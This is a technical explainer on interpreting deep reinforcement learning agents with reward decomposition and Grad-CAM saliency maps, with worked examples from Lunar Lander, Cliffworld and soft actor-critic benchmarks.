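# Explaining deep reinforcement learning policies with reward decomposition and Grad-CAM saliency, and the agents and problems these tools fit

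## What the two tools explain and what reinforcement learning provides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions or estimates their value, and the basis for its choices is spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights that no one can interpret directly. Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make these choices understandable, and reward decomposition and Grad-CAM are two of its tools. Reward decomposition explains a choice by the kinds of reward the agent expects from each action. Grad-CAM explains it by the parts of the input image that raised the chosen action's score.

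Both tools can be tried on a decision in Lunar Lander, a small simulation that researchers use as a test problem. A craft sinks towards a landing pad, and at each step the agent fires one of three engines or does nothing. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation page for the standard version, the agent loses 0.3 points for every frame of main-engine thrust and 100 for a crash, and gains 100 for a safe landing. It also gains points for moving nearer to the pad and for slowing down, loses some for tilting, and gains 10 for each leg on the ground. Suppose the agent fires the main engine close to the pad. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues examined this same choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a founding paper for reward decomposition.

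An onlooker may want to know which expected rewards favoured the burn, such as avoiding a crash, earning the landing bonus or gaining points for losing speed. They may also want to know which parts of the input the network responded to, such as the ground, the craft's angle or a patch of sky irrelevant to landing. In *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, a user study with non-experts, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) described saliency maps as showing "the focus of attention" and reward-decomposition bars as showing "predictions of future types of rewards".

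Neither tool can replace the other. A heatmap that highlights the ground is equally consistent with an agent that brakes to avoid a crash and one that brakes to collect the points for low speed. Reward bars can attribute an engine burn to the crash penalty, but they don't show what in the input made a crash seem likely. A heatmap over a picture also requires an agent trained on images of the screen, whereas the standard lander's input is eight numbers (position, velocity, angle, rotation rate and the contact of each leg).

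### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) writes as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward function $R$ returns one number per step. A policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It may fix one action or give a probability to each.

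The last element is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step before it arrives. Juozapaitis and colleagues set it to 0.99. A crash 100 steps away then counts for $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of its 100-point penalty, or about 37 points, while one frame of thrust now carries a penalty of 0.3 points. Counting only these two penalties, one frame of thrust lowers the expected total penalty if it makes that crash one percentage point less likely.

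Agents need an estimate of such trade-offs for every action at once, and the Q-value supplies it:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{first } a \text{ in } s,\ \text{then } \pi \,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The action with the highest Q-value is the greedy action. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy also picks the first action, so it measures how good the state is without comparing the actions available in it.

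If an agent's Q-values are 85 for firing the main engine and 60 for doing nothing, an onlooker can see that the engine ranks 25 points higher, but not which rewards make up the difference. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a racing game in which the agent swerves, and the Q-values don't show whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. The researchers address this by learning a separate Q-value for each reward component.

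### Three kinds of network

In a small grid world a table can hold every Q-value. A video game has far too many states for that. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a neural network in place of the table and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. The input was a stack of the last four screen images, because a single image does not fully determine the situation in the game. The network had one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each output was that action's estimated Q-value. Training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the Q-value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After each step the agent stores what happened in a memory. It then draws past steps at random and nudges its weights to shrink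 the squared error

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

where $s'$ is the next state. While learning, the agent took random actions part of the time, at first always and later in one case out of ten, so that it also gathered experience of actions it ranked low. Mnih and colleagues also changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training. This kept learning stable across games with very different scores, but they conceded that the agent could then not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

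An actor-critic agent learns its policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) trained such agents on Atari games, motor control and 3D maze navigation. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) describes the Atari version as a single network with two outputs. The actor uses a softmax layer to turn one raw score per action (a logit) into a probability. The critic estimates the state value $V(s)$, a single number for the whole state. Training raises an action's probability when the action turns out better than $V(s)$ predicted and lowers it when the action turns out worse. For continuous actions, such as a throttle setting, Qing and colleagues describe a variant in which the actor outputs the setting itself and the critic estimates a Q-value for the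 state and action together.

Both kinds of agent usually begin with a convolutional network when the input is an image. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The results for one filter form a feature map, a grid that keeps the rough layout of the image. Because the layer applies the same filter at every position, the filter can respond to a ball or an enemy ship anywhere in the image. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls convolutional networks "shift-invariant feature recognizers" for this reason. Between layers, a rectifier, or ReLU, sets negative values to zero.

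The sizes of a network's convolutional layers affect how much detail a heatmap can show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes a widely used Atari network. Its first layer has 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, the second has 64 filters of 4 × 4 that move two positions at a time, and the third has 64 filters of 3 × 3 that move one. An image of 84 × 84 pixels shrinks to grids of 20 × 20, then 9 × 9, then 7 × 7, and each of the 49 cells in the last grid draws on a patch of the image 36 pixels wide. A fully connected layer of 512 units then combines all cells of all 64 maps, and the output layer gives one Q-value per action. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) note in *Grad-CAM* that convolutional features retain spatial information that fully connected layers lose. Their method therefore uses the last convolutional layer, where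 it adds up the feature maps, each weighted by how strongly the chosen output depends on it.

### What the general definition leaves out

Little of this machinery belongs to reinforcement learning as such. The general definition contains states, actions, transition probabilities, one scalar reward per step with its discount, and some policy to improve. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that the agent does not know the transition and reward functions in advance and has to learn from what it experiences. Backgammon and robot control both fit this description. It does not promise any of the following:

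- **A reward that is a sum of meaningful parts.** Juozapaitis and colleagues observe that typical settings mix the types of reward into one lump sum. The standard lander returns a single total, even though its documentation names the terms. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a separate version for research on multiple objectives, returns four numbers: crash or landing, "shaping" points for progress along the way, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel.
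- **A learned Q-function.** Policy-based methods can adjust the policy directly, from the returns that the agent collects.
- **Image input.** The lander's eight numbers are a perfectly ordinary state.
- **Convolutional layers.** The lander agent of Juozapaitis and colleagues had one hidden layer of 64 units and no filters.
- **Gradients that someone can read.** A gradient measures how much an output would change with a small change in some earlier value. A policy may be a decision tree, which has no gradient, or a network whose owner does not release the weights.
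- **A small set of discrete actions.** Gymnasium also offers a lander whose action is a pair of throttle values.
- **A simulator.** The definition requires an environment that responds to actions, not one that lets a researcher return to an earlier moment and try something else.

### Built in or made afterwards, for one decision or for many

Surveys of the field classify explanations by when they are made. Milani and colleagues use "intrinsic" only for models that people can understand directly, such as small decision trees, and call an explanation "post-hoc" when someone makes it for an existing model. Grad-CAM is post-hoc, so anyone with access to a suitable trained agent can use it. Selvaraju and colleagues stress that it needs no change to the network and no retraining, and *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), which adapted it to game-playing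 agents, also presents its heatmaps as post-hoc explanations.

Reward decomposition takes more planning because, as Milani and colleagues describe it, the designer splits the reward before the agent starts learning. The agent then learns a Q-value for each component during training, so the explanation is built in, but it makes the agent only partly interpretable. Decomposition makes the network's outputs easier to read, but the network is still as opaque inside as any other. A small decision tree is more fully interpretable because a person can follow it from the top to the chosen action.

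Building the explanation into the agent ties it more closely to the decision. If an agent chooses by the sum of its component Q-values, the numbers in the explanation are the same ones that determined the choice. With a post-hoc method, faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determined the policy's output, has to be established in some other way. Milani and colleagues caution that after-the-fact rationalisations in natural language can be plausible without being valid, and can raise people's trust in an agent without grounds. The same concern applies to heatmaps.

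Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision in one state, while a global explanation describes the agent's overall behavior, for example through a decision tree that imitates the whole policy or a selection of informative episodes. Reward decomposition and Grad-CAM are both local. Even a large set of heatmaps supports a global explanation only after someone finds a pattern in them and checks it on states outside the set.

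In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) searched for papers up to 2024 and sorted them by what each method explains and how. He counts 176 works that explain the policy as a whole, 13 that explain a sequence of steps and 90 that explain a single action. Grad-CAM and reward decomposition both fall in the single-action group. He places Grad-CAM under "feature importance", among the methods that compute saliency maps from gradients. He counts 7 works of this kind, compared with 10 that blur or mask parts of the image and observe how the policy responds, and 15 that use attention mechanisms, which are modules that weight certain regions of the input. He places reward decomposition under "expected outcomes", where 8 of the 10 works that explain actions by reward use it.

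Milani and colleagues put the two tools in different main classes. They too place saliency maps under feature importance, as the immediate context of an action, but they group reward decomposition with methods that trace behaviour to the agent's past experience or to parts of the decision problem. The disagreement is mostly about how to sort the methods. Saulières sorts them by what they explain, which is one action in both cases, while Milani and colleagues sort them by the source of the explanation, which is the reward function for reward decomposition and the screen image for saliency maps.

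## Training an agent on a reward split into parts

Reward decomposition begins before training, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Name the reward components. For the lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight: the crash penalty, the landing bonus, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel, and four "shaping" terms for the craft's angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed.
2. Make the environment return the components as a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single total.
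3. Give the network one Q-output per component for every action. The lander has four actions, so eight components need 32 outputs, where an ordinary deep Q-network has four.
4. Add up the component Q-values of each action and take the action with the highest sum.

Returning the parts separately often takes little programming, because the environment's code already computes the terms before adding them. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for eight standard control tasks without changing the tasks or their total rewards. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model identifies the meaningful components in a reward function's Python code and rewrites the function to return each one. In either case, a programmer can check the new code by confirming that the parts add up to the original reward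 at every step.

Reward clipping, which Mnih and colleagues used on Atari games, would fail this check. If a designer clips the lander's reward components separately, a crash and a frame of thrust each count as −1. A step with both then gets −2 instead of the −1 that clipping the total would give, so the agent learns a different task.

### Why the component values add up

The procedure relies on a short piece of algebra. Let the reward be a sum of components, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$, and let the component Q-value $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the Q-value counted in component $c$ alone. The ordinary Q-value is then

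$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The middle step uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even if the components depend on each other, as fuel use and crashes surely do. Each component can be a complicated function of the state, as long as the environment adds the components to get the reward.

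The policy $\pi$ is the same on both sides of the equation and in every term of the sum. If the crash and fuel components are computed under different policies, the result no longer follows. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) note in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the components must also share a discount factor.

Components can also have weights, and the Q-value is then the weighted sum of the component Q-values. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this lets a designer change the weights and immediately see how the existing policy scores under the new ones. The new sum does not show how the agent would behave after retraining with those weights.

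### Earlier reasons for splitting a reward

Researchers first split rewards for purposes other than explanation. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a complex agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. To coordinate them, a central program adds up their Q-values and picks the action with the highest sum. The system reached a globally optimal policy when the subagents learned with SARSA, a rule that updates a Q-value towards the value of the action the agent takes next, but not when each subagent used ordinary Q-learning on its own reward.

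van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to learn faster. Their method, HRA, gives each component its own output "head" on a shared network. A single component often depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its Q-values easier to learn than those of the total. In one experiment an agent collected five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, and HRA had one component per location. It clearly outperformed a deep Q-network of identical structure. When the researchers also gave each head only the agent's position and the fruit at its own location, HRA improved further, while a deep Q-network on the same stripped-down structure got worse.

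They then applied HRA to the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate component for every pellet, fruit and ghost. The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. The researchers helped it considerably by extracting the objects' positions from the screen beforehand and adding a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost.

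The Ms. Pac-Man agent would have made a poor subject for explanation, regardless of its score. Its component values assume a policy that moves at random, because such values are simple to learn and often good enough for navigation. They can be added together, since every component assumes the same policy. But a pellet's value describes what Ms. Pac-Man could expect from it if she moved at random, which is not how the agent moves.

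### Three choices of next action

After each step, the agent adjusts the Q-value of every component $c$ towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward just received in that component and $s'$ is the next state. The methods differ in the next action $a'$ that they put into this formula, and the choice decides whose future the component Q-values describe.

| Update rule | Next action $a'$ | What the component Q-values describe |
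|---|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the highest Q-value in component $c$ alone | A different policy for each component |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action that the exploring agent takes next | The policy together with its random exploratory actions |
| Decomposed Q-learning | The action with the highest sum over all components | The greedy policy that the agent follows after training |

For example, suppose there is no discounting and the next state offers two actions, each of which ends the episode. Action $x$ brings 4 points in the first component and 0 in the second, or (4, 0), and action $y$ brings (0, 3). The agent can take only one of them, and $x$ is better, so the state is worth 4.

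HRA calculates the first component's value as if the agent will take $x$ and the second's as if it will take $y$. These values are 4 and 3, so HRA rates the state at 7. If the agent could instead take a safe alternative worth 5, it would wrongly move to this state and collect 4. More training doesn't correct this, because every update still uses each component's own best action.

Decomposed Q-learning adds up the component values for each action before comparing actions. Action $x$ totals 4 and $y$ totals 3, so both components use their values for $x$. Those values are 4 and 0, which sum to less than 5, so the agent correctly prefers the alternative worth 5.

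The values that decomposed SARSA learns depend on how the agent explores. If the agent acts at random one time in ten, choosing $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, it takes $x$ 95% of the time. The component values are then $0.95 \times 4 = 3.8$ and $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$. Their sum of 3.95 is nearly right, and the agent again chooses the safe alternative. But the second component still shows a small expected reward that the agent would never collect once exploration is switched off.

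#### How HRA's error grows

HRA's error comes from adding up the components' maximum values instead of taking the maximum of their sum. The sum of the maxima is never smaller, and it is larger whenever the components favour different actions. If ten components each give 1 point for a different action, HRA's estimate for the state is 10, but the agent can collect only 1. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA's target values generally do not lead to an optimal policy, but accepted this in return for faster learning.

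The error can also stop an agent from ever reaching a goal. Laroche and colleagues describe a state where the agent can move to either of two goals, which ends the episode, or stay put. Suppose moving to either goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. By HRA's rule, staying put is worth $0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$, because each component's value is calculated as if the agent will move to that component's goal on the next step. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent stays forever. The researchers call such a state an attractor.

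They found the same behaviour in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent trained by HRA's rule went straight to the centre of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. Lowering the factor to 0.4 made the agent near-optimal but also very short-sighted, because a fruit ten steps away then counts for only $0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$ of its value. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, this agent could no longer detect distant fruits.

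Laroche and colleagues proposed an alternative, "empathic" planning, which uses the same next action as decomposed Q-learning. With the discount factor still at 0.9, it played nearly as well as the short-sighted agent and coped better with noise. However, it had trouble collecting the last fruits because the ghost penalties outweighed the fruit rewards even when the ghosts were far away.

Laroche and colleagues proved that the sum of the components converges to the optimal Q-value under this rule if every component has access to the full state. Many designs deliberately break that condition to speed up learning. For example, a component may receive only the agent's position and one fruit. Those inputs are not enough to predict whether the policy will go for another fruit first, so they don't determine the overall greedy action. Laroche and colleagues never saw the method fail to converge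 in their experiments, but they could not guarantee convergence with partial inputs.

### Convergence and the Cliffworld test

An agent needs only the correct total to choose actions, but an explanation also needs each part to be correct. For example, the parts (4, 0) and (1, 3) have the same total but would give different explanations. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues addressed this by adapting an algorithm that Kok and Vlassis had published in 2004 for teams of cooperating agents. They treated each reward component as if it were an agent and called the result decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ.

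Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component Q-value in drQ converges, with probability 1, to the true component Q-value of the optimal policy. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate. Ordinary Q-learning converges because each update is, on average, a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. The proof for drQ was harder because its component updates lack this property early on. The greedy action can keep changing, and each change alters the values that the components should estimate. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that the property appears after a finite number of updates. Roughly speaking, the sum of the components behaves like ordinary Q-learning and eventually ranks the actions correctly,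 and from then on each component estimates the value of a fixed policy.

If the two actions in the earlier example tied, bringing (4, 0) and (0, 4), both would be optimal and the state would be worth 4, but its component values would depend on which action the policy takes.

The theorem covers agents that store their Q-values in a table. For larger problems Juozapaitis and colleagues built a deep version, drDQN, which has no such guarantee. It works like an ordinary deep Q-network with one loss per component. For each stored step, it finds the next action with the highest summed Q-value,

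$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s', a'; \theta'_c)$$

and moves every component towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s', a^+; \theta'_c)$, or towards $r_c$ alone if the episode has ended. The weights $\theta'_c$ belong to a copy of the network that the program freezes and refreshes only periodically, so that the estimates do not chase themselves. The components may have separate networks or share their first layers.

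Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the deep versions of all three rules in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate the component values exactly. The agent moves north, east, south or west. Some cells contain cliffs (−10 points), gold bars (+10) or monsters. One treasure is worth 1 point and another 15. The reward has four components, one each for cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. Cliffs, monsters and treasures end the episode. The best policy goes around the cliffs, avoids the monster and reaches the larger treasure.

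The researchers first measured how well each agent played, averaging five training runs with ten test games at each point. Decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA learned the optimal policy, but HRA did not. To measure the accuracy of the explanations, the researchers used the known rules of the grid to calculate the exact component Q-values of the agent's current greedy policy at each stage of training. They then averaged the absolute differences between the exact and learned values. This average fell to nearly zero for decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA but stayed large for HRA.

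In the cell directly below the treasure, for example, the HRA agent moved right, hit the wall, and stayed there until the episode timed out. Its treasure component had reasonable values, but its gold component predicted extra gold for every action except moving up. This is because moving up ends the episode, whereas after hitting the wall the agent could in principle still fetch the gold. The treasure component's values were computed as if the agent would take the treasure on its next move. The agent's total value for moving right therefore included both rewards, though it collected neither. Anyone reading the component values would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the gold.

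The evidence against HRA is strong because theory and experiment agree. The case for preferring decomposed Q-learning to decomposed SARSA rests mostly on argument, since the two methods were about equally accurate in Cliffworld. Juozapaitis and colleagues correctly object that SARSA's component values include the effects of exploration, so the values for a path along a cliff may include a penalty for falls that the trained agent never has. The designer can't simply reduce exploration, because an explanation compares the chosen action with others, and the agent has to try those others to learn their values.

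Cliffworld is also an easy test for a "deep" method. Each component had a linear network whose input marked only the agent's cell. Such a network has a separate weight for every cell and action, so it is effectively a table, and the results confirm the theorem roughly where it already applied. In Lunar Lander, where the networks had a hidden layer, the agents trained with decomposed Q-learning and decomposed SARSA learned to land consistently, while HRA's policy kept getting worse. Juozapaitis and colleagues had no exact component values to compare with there.

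HRA was still used for explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) trained its agents with HRA, updating each head individually, and checked in a simulated highway that HRA learned about as well as training on the undivided reward. Good driving does not show that the component values describe the agent's own policy, which is where HRA is weak. Other work used the same next action for every component. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) contrasts HRA's rule with that of RD², a 2020 method that picks the next action by the highest sum, as decomposed Q-learning does. A survey, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), still presents decomposed Q-learning as an example of explaining agents by their rewards.

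### Continuous actions

A network with one output per action cannot handle a throttle that takes any value between 0 and 1. HRA's successors met this problem too. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes HDPG, a method that extends HRA to continuous actions and adjusts the weights of the components during training, again to make learning more efficient. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to help designers find out why an agent fails to learn, and give a three-step template for adapting actor-critic agents that learn a Q-function:

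1. Give the Q-network one output per reward component instead of a single output.
2. Apply the agent's usual Q-value update to each component, with that component's reward in place of the total.
3. Add up the components again before using them to improve the policy.

SAC-D applies the template to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous control. In SAC, the policy network learns to output actions with higher Q-values, and the next action in each update comes from the current policy. In SAC-D, every component uses that same action, so the component values all describe one policy, which avoids HRA's error.

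SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, which prevents it from settling on one behaviour too early. This entropy bonus is larger when the policy gave the chosen action a lower probability. Because the agent maximises the bonus along with the task reward, the task's own components do not add up to the full Q-value. SAC-D therefore treats the bonus as an extra component, with the reward $-\gamma\alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. MacGlashan and colleagues print this term without its minus sign, although they include the sign in their formula for ordinary SAC.

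#### Taking the minimum of the sum

The template alone produced an agent, SAC-D-Naive, that performed worse than SAC, partly because of how it guarded against overestimated Q-values. A policy trained to maximize Q-values tends to choose actions that the network has rated too highly, so SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates. SAC-D-Naive takes the lower estimate for each component separately, which is too pessimistic.

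Suppose one network estimates two components at (10, −4), for a total of 6, and the other estimates them at (7, −2), for a total of 5. SAC-D-Naive takes the lower value of each component, which gives (7, −4). That totals 3, which is too low and matches neither network. HRA's total is too high because it adds up maxima. SAC-D compares the two totals first and then takes all its component values from the network with the lower total, in this case (7, −2). It applies the minimum to the total because the policy seeks out actions with a high total.

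#### Conflicting gradients

The other difficulty is that the components share a network. Each component produces a gradient, the direction in which the shared weights should change to reduce that component's error. These gradients can point in opposite directions, and a component with very large errors can outweigh the rest. To address this, MacGlashan and colleagues added Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from research on networks that learn several tasks at once. At every training step, CAGrad searches for a weighting of the gradients that most improves the component that improves least. In practice, it tended to give less weight to components with large errors.

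#### The benchmark

MacGlashan and colleagues tested SAC and three decomposed versions of it on Lunar Lander with continuous throttles, two variants of a two-legged walker, and five simulated robots: Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each method ten times per environment, using SAC settings published by other researchers, and scored the final policies relative to SAC's average. These scores measure task performance, not the accuracy of the component values.

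Across all eight environments, SAC-D-Naive scored significantly below SAC. Its training curves fell behind SAC's in some environments and kept up in others. SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly above SAC overall, though its results varied more. It did significantly better than SAC on the harder walking course, which has obstacles. The researchers suspected that this advantage might be an artifact of their training set-up, in which separate machines collected experience and updated the network at their own pace. They repeated the comparison with collection and updates synchronized, and SAC-D with CAGrad still did better. They suggest that learning several predictions at once may sometimes help the network, but don't claim to know when.

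SAC-D without CAGrad was close to SAC in most environments, but with Ant, a four-legged robot, it did worse than every other method, including SAC-D-Naive. MacGlashan and colleagues found that even an untrained Ant rarely fails in a way that ends the episode, so the agent's memory held few examples of such failures. When one came up in training, the predictions were wrong by enough to destabilise learning, because all future progress, control costs and survival bonuses stop at once. SAC may have been less affected because some of these errors cancel out in a single total, as when lost progress offsets saved control costs.

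To test this diagnosis, the researchers trained both methods on a version of Ant whose episodes never end early. Both improved, and the gap between them shrank considerably. A designer who pays attention to how episodes end, and how often such endings appear in the training data, may therefore not need CAGrad, which would save a good deal of time. On the harder walking course, SAC completed 174 training steps per second and SAC-D 142, but SAC-D with CAGrad completed only 26 because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

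## Reading a choice from its component values

The 32 component Q-values that the lander agent produces for every state are too many to read at a glance. Most questions concern just two actions, though: why did the agent do this and not that? Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, proposed answering them with a reward difference explanation, or RDX. It subtracts the component Q-values of one action from those of the other:

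$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason against it. Because the component Q-values add up to the total, the differences add up to the lead of $a_1$ over $a_2$. Suppose a lander's two actions compare as follows:

| Component | Action 1 minus action 2 |
|---|---|
| Distance from the pad | +6 |
| Velocity | +5 |
| Crash | +3 |
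| Angle | −7 |
| Fuel | −3 |
| Total | +4 |

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Five differences are easy to take in, but a reward can have many more parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had over ten. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens the list. Erwig and colleagues defined it as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second set, of disadvantages, that shows why none of those advantages can be left out. With $d$ as the total disadvantage, the two sets are

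$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|, \qquad \mathrm{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

$$v = \sum_{c \in \mathrm{MSX}^+} \Delta_c - \min_{c \in \mathrm{MSX}^+} \Delta_c, \qquad \mathrm{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M} |M| \ \text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

The quantity $v$ is the "just-insufficient advantage", which remains when the positive set loses its smallest member. A short greedy procedure finds both sets:

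1. Add up the disadvantages. Here $d = 7 + 3 = 10$.
2. Collect advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$. Distance alone gives 6, which is too little. Distance and velocity give 11, so the positive set is {distance, velocity}.
3. Subtract the smallest advantage in that set. This gives $v = 11 - 5 = 6$.
4. Collect disadvantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds $v$. Angle alone gives 7, so the negative set is {angle}.

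The greedy order works because no two advantages have a larger sum than the two largest. The negative set shows that both advantages are necessary, because the angle penalty of 7 outweighs either distance (6) or velocity (5) alone. If several sets of the same size qualify, Juozapaitis and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum and break ties by a fixed ordering of the component names. When $a_1$ is better in every component, both sets are empty.

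How much an MSX shortens the chart depends on the task, and it doesn't shorten it at all when every reason is needed. Erwig and colleagues tried it on a grid with nine reward components, where an agent collects fruit and risks being struck by lightning. In one state, moving right had a total disadvantage of 0.20 compared with moving up, but three fruits together worth 0.22 outweighed it. A single fruit was enough to explain moving right instead of left. Across all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one component sufficed in the vast majority of cases.

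Minimal sufficient explanations came from planning research, where Khan, Poupart and Black published them in 2009 for problems with known transition probabilities. Their explanations had to prove that the chosen action was better than every alternative, assuming the worst possible value for any reason left out. Explanations are shorter when they compare two actions at a time and use the disadvantages the agent predicted instead of the worst case.

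### What follows from a chart, and what doesn't

In the example, a reader may conclude that the agent's estimates put action 1 ahead by 4 points, and that the expected gains in distance and velocity outweigh all the expected losses. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) call an explanation "sound" when its parts account exactly for the difference between the two Q-values.

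Lin and colleagues also extended the MSX to agents that combine their predictions non-linearly, where subtracting one action's predictions from the other's no longer gives parts that add up to the difference in Q-values. Their method follows a straight line from one action's predictions to the other's, averages the combining function's slope for each prediction along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the prediction. Suppose an agent multiplies two predictions, which are (1, 2) for one action and (3, 4) for the other. The Q-values are 2 and 12. Both predictions rise by 2, and the average slopes are 3 and 2, so the parts are 6 and 4, which add up to the difference of 10. The greedy procedure then works on these parts as before.

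The crash component can still matter even though the example's MSX leaves it out. If the velocity advantage were 3 instead of 5, distance and velocity would total only 9, and the explanation would need the crash component too. The MSX also compares action 1 with only one alternative, so it doesn't show that action 1 is the best available.

A difference also doesn't show how high or low the two values are. The +3 for crashing could come from values of −1 and −4 or from −91 and −94, and in the second case the agent expects to crash almost regardless of what it does. Plotting the component Q-values next to their differences helps distinguish these cases.

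A component's value also doesn't show when the reward is expected. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash penalty of −100, a crash component of −37 could mean a certain crash in 100 steps or a 37% chance of one now. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component's expected reward by time step, which would separate the two cases.

Component names can mislead too. According to Gymnasium, the lander also gets −100 for leaving the screen and +100 for coming to rest anywhere, on or off the pad. A bar labelled "crash" may therefore refer to drifting off sideways. More generally, the chart depends on how the designer split the reward.

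### What the charts revealed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built a viewer in which a developer steps through a recorded landing and compares any two actions at any moment. When they compared firing the main engine with doing nothing for an agent close to the pad, the MSX consisted of shaping rewards for velocity and distance from the pad, which designers add to guide learning. They had expected crash avoidance to matter most there. Shaping rewards also made up the MSX at other decision points, for agents trained with either decomposed Q-learning or decomposed SARSA. The researchers considered this important because the designer ultimately wants a safe landing, and the shaping rewards are only a means to it.

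The same chart also has a less worrying explanation. An RDX compares taking each action for a single step and then following the same policy. A step lasts a fiftieth of a second in the simulator's code, *lunar_lander.py*. A competent agent that does nothing now can fire the engine on the next step and still land, so the expected crash penalty barely differs between the two actions, while speed and distance differ immediately. The chart alone doesn't show whether the agent neglects crashes or can reliably avoid them. A longer lapse, such as leaving the engine off for a full second, would be more informative. *TalkToAgent* lets users make this kind of comparison by holding an alternative action over a chosen interval and comparing the simulated outcomes.

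The HRA agent, which never learned to land, either rose until it left the screen or toppled over and fell. In a state shortly before a crash, the RDX showed that the agent favoured doing nothing over firing the main engine because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the agent ended the episode early to escape further penalties. The RDX bars correctly show which component values produced the choice, but those values are poor predictions of what will happen, as they were in Cliffworld.

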